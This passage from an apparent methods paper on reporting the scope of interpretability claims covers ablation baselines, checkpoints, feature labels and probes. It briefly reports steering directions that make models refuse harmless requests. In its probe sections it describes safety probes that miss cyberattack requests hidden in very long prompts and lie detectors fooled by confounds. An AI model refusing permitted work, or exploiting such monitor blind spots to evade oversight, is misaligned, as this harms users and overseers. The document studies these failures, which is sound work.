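Here m(∅) is the score of the fully ablated model, which depends entirely on the reference inputs. Suppose the full model scores 3.56 and the circuit scores 3.10. If the fully ablated model scores 0, favoring neither name, the faithfulness is 87%. If the reference inputs make it score −3.56, favoring "John", the faithfulness is 94%, even though the full model and circuit scores are the same.

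Fixed pairs make results comparable, but they favour methods that search with the same pairs. On GPT-2 small, one search method got a distance of 0.03 from the full model's behaviour when it used the counterfactuals and 0.29 when it used means (0 is best). Mueller and colleagues expected this because the evaluation also uses counterfactuals. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, which let them count correctly identified connections. On that model, means scored slightly higher than counterfactuals, 0.78 against 0.73 (1 is perfect). This is a small difference in one model, but it suggests that the counterfactuals' large advantage on GPT-2 small comes mostly from the match between search and evaluation.

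### How much the circuit varies

Using one fixed pairing of test prompts and reference inputs doesn't show how much the result depends on the pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a connection's importance as a random quantity because it depends on which test prompt and reference input the researchers draw. When they calculated this importance exactly for each pair in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation was often close to half its mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

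They then repeated the whole search on 100 datasets, each drawn with replacement from the same prompts. The circuits had an average Jaccard index (one minus the Jaccard distance) of 0.561. Two equally large circuits with that index share about 72% of their connections. The index was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Oddly, new prompts changed the circuits less than redrawing the old ones did. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, but it's unclear why new prompts would contain less noise.

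One of their comparisons changed only the reference activations, keeping the same search method, model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) and task (completing a year later than the one in the prompt). Replacing means with activations from paired prompts gave a circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.571 relative to the circuit found with means. Using a separate mean for each token position gave 0.298. These circuits have only 16 to 33 connections, so a few changes move the index a lot. Still, the two circuits that differed most both came from methods a paper could call "mean ablation". Varying the strength of noise in GPT-2 small also changed which components came out as important.

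They recommend reporting the average index over at least 100 resampled datasets and suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend using more than one kind of reference input. Their circuits all come from one family of search methods and three simple tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to other work.

However, a mechanism can be stable even when the list of its connections changes between extractions. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for their copying task three times under each condition. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared all three times, but across all models, a circuit from one extraction had 99–102% of its original accuracy on the data of another. The three lists were different selections from a largely interchangeable set of connections.

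The same study shows how a conclusion can depend on the replacement values. Makou and colleagues sorted tokens by how common they are in the training data and found some connections for only one frequency band. Adding these connections helped about two percentage points more on their own band than on the others. This difference was statistically significant in all five models with resample ablation but in none with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. They conclude that the difference is probably a product of resampling. This is less certain for the three largest models, where the difference was two to four times larger under mean ablation than under resampling, though not significant, and where zero ablation left performance so close to chance that there was little left to compare.

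### What to report about the reference inputs

Readers first need the rule for building the reference inputs. For example, Makou and colleagues replace the five repeated tokens with random tokens from the same frequency band and leave the other positions unchanged. If the reference inputs are built by adding noise, readers need to know which tokens receive it, its distribution and its scale.

A paper should also say how it pairs reference inputs with test prompts. For resample ablation, it should say whether each prompt has a fixed or random partner, and whether the partner shares its template. For mean ablation, it should say which activations go into each average. For example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small, states that its means come from 96 Mary-and-John prompts, pooled over all token positions. Pooling has a large effect. If a head is active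 at only one of about fifteen tokens, the pooled mean keeps about a fifteenth of its signal, whereas a mean for that position would keep whatever part of the signal is constant across prompts.

The reported number of reference inputs should be the number used to compute each average, not the total. A hundred sentences spread over 15 templates leave about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score was still rising at that number.

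The last item, the information that the reference inputs leave unchanged, is the hardest to state because no list can be complete. It helps to ask which shared facts a model could use for the task. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". This swap finds components that deal with the person, but not those that determine that the answer is a country, because the answer is a country in both cases. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, the entry could read: "The reference sentences keep the template and the fact that a name comes next. They change all three names and contain no repeated name."

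Repeating the main result with a second kind of replacement is a useful check on this entry. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran their experiments on six tasks with zero ablation, repeated them with mean ablation, and report that their conclusions held. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests four kinds of replacement. Its method for finding backup heads scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four, while the simpler method of ablating one head at a time ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means. If a repeat is impractical, authors can at least say what they are not claiming, as *Circuit Condensation* does by noting that its circuits may not work when all other activity is set to zero.

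## Identifying the model and the length of its inputs

Researchers get replacement activations by running a model on reference inputs, and the model's name often isn't enough to reproduce those activations. "Pythia-410m", for example, can mean the weights from any of ten training runs with different random seeds. The original run alone has 154 saved checkpoints.

### What to record about the model

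*Circuit Condensation* gives each model's full repository name, such as "google/gemma-3-1b-it", which includes the developer, version, size and tuning ("it" stands for "instruction-tuned"). A repository's owner can replace its files without changing the name, so it's safer to add the revision hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository.

A base model has only learned to continue text. A chat model starts from the base model's weights and gets further training on conversations, so its activations differ even on the same text. Researchers usually give it different text as well. A chat template puts markers around the user's message to show who is speaking, and a system prompt puts instructions before it. Activations at each token depend on the text before it, so these additions can change the activations at the user's own words.

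The template can also determine where researchers read the activations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied refusal at the last token before the model's answer. In the chat model, this was the template's last token. The base model has no template, so they used the line break after the instruction.

Many models expect a special start-of-sequence token before the first word. Leaving it out moves every word one position earlier. The activation at this token is also often extreme. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a few active features. They counted activations over six times the average size as outliers, and in Gemma v1 2B every outlier was at the start token. An average over all token positions can therefore change noticeably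 depending on whether it includes that token.

Numerical precision is the number of digits the computer keeps. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3-8B in BF16, a 16-bit format that can only represent multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If two names have logits in that range, a true difference of 0.05 comes out as either 0 or 0.125. This rounding matters less for an average over many prompts, but it could change the result of a search that ranks connections by very small effects.

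Analysis libraries may change a model's weights. Haklay and colleagues used TransformerLens, which can subtract the mean from each component's output. A model like GPT-2 would subtract that mean in the next step anyway, so the model's final output stays the same, but its activations change. For example, (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0). A probe that adds up the three numbers would get 6 from the original and 0 from the processed version.

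Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, report a related change that can also affect the output. They first trained models with RMSNorm, which only rescales the activations. For the next training stage, they loaded the same weights into models with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 2) into roughly (1.4, 0.5, 0.9), while LayerNorm turns it into roughly (1.2, −1.2, 0).

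*Circuit Condensation* usefully compares its analysis code with the unmodified model. The attention outputs matched to within 6 parts in 10 million and the logits to within 0.0006. Checking only the logits would have missed the subtracted mean in the TransformerLens example. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often precision or library settings change a circuit, so the practical importance of these settings is unclear, but recording them takes only a line.

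### Checkpoints and model sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced circuits for four simple tasks, including the Mary-and-John sentences, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over.

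The algorithm changed much less. Models with at least 160 million parameters followed roughly the same steps as GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. To test each step, the researchers ablated the heads responsible and compared the effect with that of ablating everything that could feed into the same step. Ablating only those heads generally produced more than half of the full effect at every checkpoint they tested after the circuit had formed.

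The same type of head can still have the opposite effect in another model family. Copy suppression heads lower the correct name's score in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where both names already have high scores and the heads mostly lower the repeated one. Larger Pythia models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may be less consistent on harder tasks, which allow more algorithms.

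Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied one task in more detail. Their prompts are like "The keys to the cabinet", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". Pythia-1b was correct on 99.0% of the sentence pairs after 2,000 training steps and on 94.8% after 143,000, when training ended. Early in training, almost all the information about whether the subject was plural reached the end of the prompt through heads 15.7 and 15.2. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important and remained so.

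None of the models examined, including ten seeds of Pythia-410m, had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. The neurons that process the subject were more stable. In Pythia-1b, 18 of the 21 in the circuit at step 18,000 were still in the final circuit. So a claim that some heads copy names or carry plurals may hold for much of training, but a claim about a specific head, such as 4.6 or 13.7, needs a specified checkpoint.

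Whether two checkpoints share a circuit also depends on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one whose training had forced 75% of its weights to zero. The overlap between the models' top ten attention heads was high when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to that of a random selection.

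Features may carry over between model sizes more easily. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved the weights of sparse autoencoders between small and large models and found that the models represent information in very similar ways. But the transfer requires a fitted map from one model's activations to the other's, so we can't assume that a direction copied unchanged from the small model means the same thing in the large one.

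### Base and chat versions

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit survives further training. Their prompts list seven boxes and their contents, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B, then kept the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model and replaced the activations of all other heads with mean values.

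| Model | Further training | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing the original weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 0.01. In the arithmetic models, the 72 heads did better than the full original Llama-7B. But when Prakash and colleagues searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original 72. Describing the original circuit as the tuned model's whole mechanism would therefore leave out about a hundred heads.

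A model's circuit for a task can change during fine-tuning even when faithfulness scores are high. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) extracts a new circuit at each of ten fine-tuning checkpoints and reports faithfulness above 80% on most tasks, but the circuits' components and connections changed during tuning.

Kissane and colleagues tested whether features transfer between a base model and its chat version. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each, then replaced the chat model's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction. In Mistral-7B, the base autoencoder damaged the chat model's predictions only slightly more than the chat autoencoder did. Results were similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but the transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually different.

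It also failed on extreme activations, many of them at start tokens and line breaks. These were under 1% of the total, but they caused such large errors that the researchers excluded them from most tests. The claim that base autoencoders work on Mistral's chat model therefore covers only the remaining tokens. The researchers fixed the problem by training the base autoencoder on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, far fewer than the 800 million in the original training.

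Galichin and colleagues separated the effects of chat text and chat weights in six newer models. The share of variance that the base autoencoders failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web text to conversations, and by only another 2–3% when the weights changed to the chat model's. The loss of explained variance was minimal in Qwen2.5, which they attribute to the many conversations in the training data of Qwen's base models. So "base" doesn't describe the same kind of training for every developer.

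A feature may have different roles in the base and chat models even when the autoencoder reconstructs both models' activations well. On roughly 13–17% of tokens, the base and chat activations pointed in clearly different directions. Of the features active in either model on those tokens, only 10–50% were active in both. A label that fits a feature in the base model may therefore be wrong in the chat model.

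Transfer can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested transfer from base to instruction-tuned weights in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. The transfer worked at five layers between layer 1 and layer 23, but not at layer 27, the deepest.

### Token positions and longer lists

Most automatic searches give each connection one importance score for the whole prompt by adding up its scores at every token. Haklay and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A connection that scores +100 at one token and −100 at another totals 0, so the search drops it. A connection that scores 5 at each of 30 tokens totals 150 and outranks one that scores 100 at the only token where it matters. On the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small, avoiding either problem changed 17–18% of the top-ranked connections, while using a different sample of prompts changed about 4%. Longer prompts could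 make both problems worse because they have more tokens to add over.

Their method scores each connection separately at each position. On prompts about years that were all the same length, it found circuits that had orders of magnitude fewer connections than the older kind and were about as faithful. For prompts of different lengths, they use a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled parts. For example, the subject is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and might be "Black Plague" in another prompt. They add up a connection's scores within each part and then average these totals over the prompts.

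A schema restricts the input domain, since every prompt needs the same parts in the same order. Haklay and colleagues used a language model to assign the words to the parts, and dropped the prompts where its assignments broke this rule, up to 10% of the data. The best schema may also depend on the model. In Llama-3-8B, the schema people had designed for GPT-2 small gave slightly less faithful circuits than schemas written by a language model. Researchers who use positions should include their schema in the paper, and those who ignore positions should say that they added up scores over the whole prompt.

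The mechanism can change with input length. Prakash and colleagues concluded that the models they studied answer questions about boxes by tracking the right box's position in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this idea on lists of 20 items. A short example is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" A model could look for the fourth pair, look for the pair containing Tim, or follow a pointer to "tea" set up earlier.

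To tell these apart, they took the activation at the end of another prompt, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. They patched this activation into the run on the first prompt. A model that uses position should then answer "jam", one that uses the name should answer "ale", and one that uses the pointer should answer "pie".

In Gemma-2 2B, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the 20-item list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the name and the pointer mattered more. The researchers found a similar mix in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When they added 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the items, Gemma-2 2B's position information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first item. A statement about such a task should give the number of items as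 well as the number of tokens, because the mechanism depends on both.

Sparse autoencoders also have a length limit, the longest stretch of text in their training. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses autoencoders trained on web text run through three chat models, in windows of 1,024 tokens for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B and 2,048 tokens for Qwen2.5 7B. At the 50,000th token of a document, such an autoencoder would get activations that depend on far more text than any it was trained on. It might still work, but tests on short windows can't show that it does.

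### Probes trained on short prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured how probes trained on short prompts perform on very long ones. The probes use activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. The short attacks were under 10,000 tokens. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and the researchers made the long attacks similarly, by adding a harmful request to code from several repositories.

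| Probe | Trained on long prompts? | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | No | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention | No | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | No | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention | Yes | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores, so harmless text can hide a harmful request. If 500 harmful tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score −0.1, the average is 4.95 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but −0.09 in a prompt of 900,000. A probe that flags positive scores would miss the attack in the longer prompt. An attention probe weights the tokens unequally, but its weights must still add up to 1. The third probe in the table averages within short windows and keeps the highest result, so text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the score.

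Length may not explain the whole drop, because the long attacks also contain much more code and use different harmful requests. But two of the probes caught nearly all of the long attacks, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Training on long prompts worked best of the four, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

False alarms can also change with length. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed no long attacks, but it flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts and only about 1% of the short ones. A paper about a probe should therefore report both error rates for each range of lengths. It should also report where the relevant text appeared in the prompt.

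### Claims about closed models

Nobody outside Google can repeat this experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash without access to its weights. The paper also describes the layer only as "from the middle of the model". Outside readers have to take the result on trust, but a laboratory can still state its claim clearly. It can give the dated version of the model and say whether users get the same weights that the researchers tested. It can describe the template, system prompt and input lengths without revealing anything about the architecture. If the number of layers is secret, it can give the layer's depth as a rough percentage.

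A laboratory could also publish a cryptographic hash of the weights. The hash wouldn't reveal the weights, but an evaluator who later got access to them could check that they were the ones used in the paper. This would be useful if the laboratory had changed the model without changing its name. Repeating the work on an open model lets outsiders check the method, though they still have to trust the result for the closed model.

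### An entry for Pythia-1b

Suppose that somebody repeats Yao and colleagues' basic test on the final version of Pythia-1b. The model and length entry could read as follows, with the precision and library settings as examples. (It could also go into a configuration file, like those that run circuit searches in *CircuitKIT* (2026).)

- **Model:** EleutherAI/pythia-1b, with 16 layers and eight attention heads per layer.
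- **Checkpoint:** step 143,000, the last one, with the revision hash of the downloaded files.
- **Tuning and template:** base model, with no chat template or system prompt.
- **Start token:** none, so "The" is at position 0.
- **Precision and processing:** 32-bit, with no changes to the weights.
- **Length:** five tokens, as in "The keys to the cabinet", with the subject at position 1 and the prediction made at position 4.
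- **Not tested:** other checkpoints, sizes and seeds, tuned versions, and longer prompts.

Yao and colleagues also tested other sentence types and examples from Wikipedia, so their own entry would need to list more input lengths. Both entries need to name the checkpoint, because the claim that head 13.7 carries most of the information about the subject is false at step 2,000.

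## Stating the domain of a feature, a probe or a direction

A circuit claim needs two sets of inputs, the prompts and the reference inputs. A claim about a feature, such as "this feature responds to mentions of living rooms", involves at least three collections of text:

1. The training text, from which the sparse autoencoder learned its features. (Researchers often call the full set of features a dictionary.)
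2. The example text, in which researchers looked for passages that activate the feature, so that a person or a language model could write a label for it.
3. The scoring text, on which they checked how well the label predicts the feature's activity.

Each collection of text needs its own entry because the collections often come from different sources. For example, Franco and colleagues traced signals on the Mary-and-John prompts but took the labels from general text. A probe also has training text and scoring text, but researchers choose its concept before they train it.

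Labelling features has become cheap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling and scoring 540 features cost about $50. GPT-4.1 wrote each label from the 40 passages that activated the feature most strongly, and a model then used the label to guess which of 100 passages activate the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates writing the labels from scoring them more carefully. It uses different articles for the two steps, and two language models each test the other's labels.

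### One neuron, three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much a neuron's label can depend on the example text. BERT, a 2018 language model, can represent a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections, then listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most.

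The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about what a song means. The Wikipedia sentences began with a date and reported an event, and the sentences from online novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labeled the neuron with confidence.

Two annotators looked at each list without knowing whether its sentences were the neuron's top ten or a random ten. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists but only 14% of the lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions, though there was no reason to think BERT uses those directions. Finding a pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

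Bolukbasi and colleagues give a partly geometric explanation. The four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic. For any direction, the top sentences from one collection are therefore likely to be neighbours and so to have something in common.

They also split each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single collection, 23–30% of the neuron–word pairs had such a trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons' activations are related to a word's frequency in all four collections, but fewer than one in ten of the trends in any collection held in the other three.

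The study annotated only 25 neurons, in a model much older and smaller than current ones. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders partly to get units that each have a single meaning, but the autoencoders depend on another dataset, the text they are trained on.

### What a dictionary learned from

In the 2024 forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues describe training two dictionaries on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both dictionaries had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one was trained on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. On conversations, the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the chat dictionary explained 81%.

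The difference was much larger for refusal. The researchers computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, then tried to rebuild it from each dictionary's features. They needed more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary. They suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the dictionary to have a feature for them.

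The dictionary's training text mattered more than the choice between the base and chat models. A dictionary trained on the base model with conversations recovered the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. These results come from one small model and one dictionary per condition, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But they mean that "we found no feature for refusal" is partly a claim about the training text.

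The entry should also identify the exact dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that dictionaries for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seed shared only 30% of their features. The entry should give the number of training tokens too. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary needs less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn features that reappear in another run, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

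### The strongest examples

Suppose a feature is active on 20,000 tokens of the example text. Someone who labels it from the top 40 examples sees 0.2% of those tokens and none of the weaker activations, which may have a different pattern.

Top examples can also be odd. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' Quora collection, the 1% of sentences that were farthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 of the 768 neurons. (The illusion persisted without these outliers, so they aren't its only cause.)

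*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* draws the examples for labeling a feature from its whole range of activations, with up to ten of the strongest and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. Authors who use only the strongest examples can make a narrower claim, for example that a feature responds to living rooms when it is most active. Either way, they should state the threshold above which they count a feature as active, since a high threshold hides the feature's behavior at low activations.

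A label can fit every example and still be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, lists as responding to web development instructions. Texts written to fit this label didn't activate the feature at all. The feature seems to respond to one programming language, Dart.

### Precision, recall and silent features

Two numbers describe how well a feature detects the concept in its label:

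precision = (texts with the concept that activate the feature) / (all texts that activate it)

recall = (texts with the concept that activate the feature) / (all texts with the concept)

Here is an invented count for a "living room" feature on 1,000 texts.

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a living room | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Doesn't mention one | 20 | 880 | 900 |
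| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Of the 80 texts that activate the feature, 60 contain the concept, so its precision is 75%. It activates on 60 of the 100 texts that contain the concept, so its recall is 60%. Someone who reads only the 80 activating texts can estimate the precision but not the recall, because they won't see the 40 texts that contain the concept without activating the feature.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If only 1% of texts mention a living room and the feature behaves as before, it activates correctly on 60 of 10,000 texts and falsely on 220. Precision falls to 21% while recall stays at 60%. A paper should therefore give the share of scoring texts that contain the concept.

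A random sample of silent texts is a poor test of recall when the concept is rare. In those 10,000 texts, only 40 of the 9,720 silent ones mention a living room. A random sample of 50 silent texts would include none of those 40 about four times out of five. The label could then score perfectly on the silent half of the test even though the feature misses 40% of the texts that mention a living room.

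Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, made a similar argument and measured the problem in 300 GPT-2 XL neurons. The neurons' labels had all scored at least 0.8 in a test with five top-activating passages and five random ones. The researchers collected phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the phrases that fit its label, and 50% of the phrases that activated it fit the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

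Huang and colleagues call the 64% figure precision and the 50% figure recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. The definitions above treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names. Authors need to report both numbers and say which definitions they use. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests such scores on image networks by corrupting the record of which inputs contain the concept. Wrongly marking extra inputs as containing the concept never lowered the share of activating inputs that fit the label, so that share can't reveal a label that is too broad.

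Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for silent features on a larger scale. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. They didn't show it the feature's label, so a bad label couldn't cause the failures. Of 1,347 features with good interpretability scores, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from real activating passages, compared with 83% for other real passages. Tian and colleagues had first dropped 79% of their sampled features because they were too rare or were no longer activated by shortened passages, so these figures cover the easier features.

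*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a living room feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. AUC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase for "living room", so its label should have read "mentions of living rooms in English".

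The same study trained probes on 113 datasets and tested some of the probes on eight altered datasets, with changes such as translation or misspelt names. Probes built from dictionary features often did worse on the altered data than ordinary probes on the raw activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* also reports that features indicating whether a question is answerable transfer inconsistently. A readable label therefore does not guarantee that a feature will work on a new kind of text.

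### What a contrast teaches a probe

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may not be the intended concept. One task in Kantamneni and colleagues' study was to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A feature that responds mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82 on this task, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the probe read the last token.

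Lie detectors have a more serious version of this problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight existing probes that differ mainly in their training data. In the first test, models answer questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely as characters such as a flat-earther. The true and false answers follow different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the second test, both answers follow the character's prompt. In the third, the false answer obeys a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. The table gives the AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the existing probes and the researchers' own.

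| What differs between the two classes in training | Different prompts | Same prompt | False answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest, with the same true fact | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instruction and answer, read from the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The answer only, after the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Whether a stated fact is true | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
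| Whether a fact is true, including cases where the prompt demands the false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions did worse than guessing when both answers came after the same prompt. The next two didn't, but they almost always ranked false answers that followed instructions above true answers that didn't. In ordinary training data, true answers usually also follow instructions, so these probes hadn't been trained to separate the two properties.

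Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe's training data to separate truth from obedience, so, as they note, its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising. The 0.976 score is better evidence, but they still expect to find more confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in all their tests for specific confounds but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

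The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions used to train a deception probe can affect its performance more than other training choices. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the token position. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts 2.5%. These percentages depend on the options tried, and dozens of instruction pairs may simply have varied more than three layers did. On one set of lies told under pressure, a probe trained with the standard pair had an AUC of 0.374, and one trained with a pair about dishonesty under pressure had an AUC of 0.697, though the researchers picked that pair after seeing the results. A paper should print both instructions word for word.

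Researchers also use contrasts to pick features out of a dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text, such as worked maths solutions, and web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into the web text. This raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, though some of the rises were small. For 248 of the remaining features, they used a language model to search for text without reasoning that activates the feature and for paraphrased reasoning that doesn't, and found such counterexamples for every feature.

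A search like this shows that errors exist but doesn't measure how common they are. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports detection rates for backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. When the researchers removed the telltale words but kept the backtracking, features from two ordinary dictionaries detected under 5% of the passages. A feature from a dictionary that works on whole chunks of text detected 66%.

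Steering directions, which researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour, also come from contrasts between two sets of inputs. Successful steering doesn't show which contrast produced the direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), different categories of refusal gave different directions, but adding any of them made the model refuse more often, even when the request was harmless. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that a concept may take up several dimensions, so that probes trained on different datasets find different directions, each a valid but partial view of the concept. Anyone who writes about "the refusal direction" therefore needs to state which two sets of instructions it came from.

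*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its deception contrast in enough detail to reproduce. The researchers placed each of 306 true facts in the assistant's answer twice, once after a system prompt for an honest assistant and once after a prompt for a deceptive one. They cut the last five words, so that the answer could still turn out true or false, and trained the probe only on the remaining tokens. They held out a fifth of the facts for testing but relied more on other kinds of test sets.

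A description of a probe's contrast pairs states what differs within a pair, what stays the same and which tokens the probe reads. It could read: "Both classes contain the same 306 true statements, without their last five words. They differ only in a system prompt that calls for honesty or deception. No training example contains a false statement, or deception that the prompt didn't ask for." The text the probe scores needs a separate description, including its length, since probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones.

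## Testing where a claim stops holding

A scope statement can describe every tested input correctly and still leave readers guessing where the claim fails, because the authors may never have looked for a failure. A search for failures has five steps:

1. Hold out whole templates, so that the test uses wordings that played no part in finding the circuit.
2. Change one property of the prompts at a time.
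3. Search for the inputs on which the explanation does worst.
4. Look at single prompts as well as averages.
5. Include prompts that the model gets wrong.

### Holding out whole templates

Circuit studies often test on held-out prompts built from the same templates as the rest, so a good score on them is no evidence about sentences that don't fit those templates.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built 32 variants of four tasks. A variant might have three people instead of two, passive sentences instead of active ones, or single letters instead of names. Each had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 others for testing it. The researchers tried the circuit from one variant, A, on the prompts of another, B:

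shortfall = (faithfulness on B of the circuit found on B) − (faithfulness on B of the circuit found on A)

They compared with B's own circuit because some prompts may be hard to explain with any small circuit. They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the variation they got by resampling the test prompts. It's best to set a rule like this before looking at the scores.

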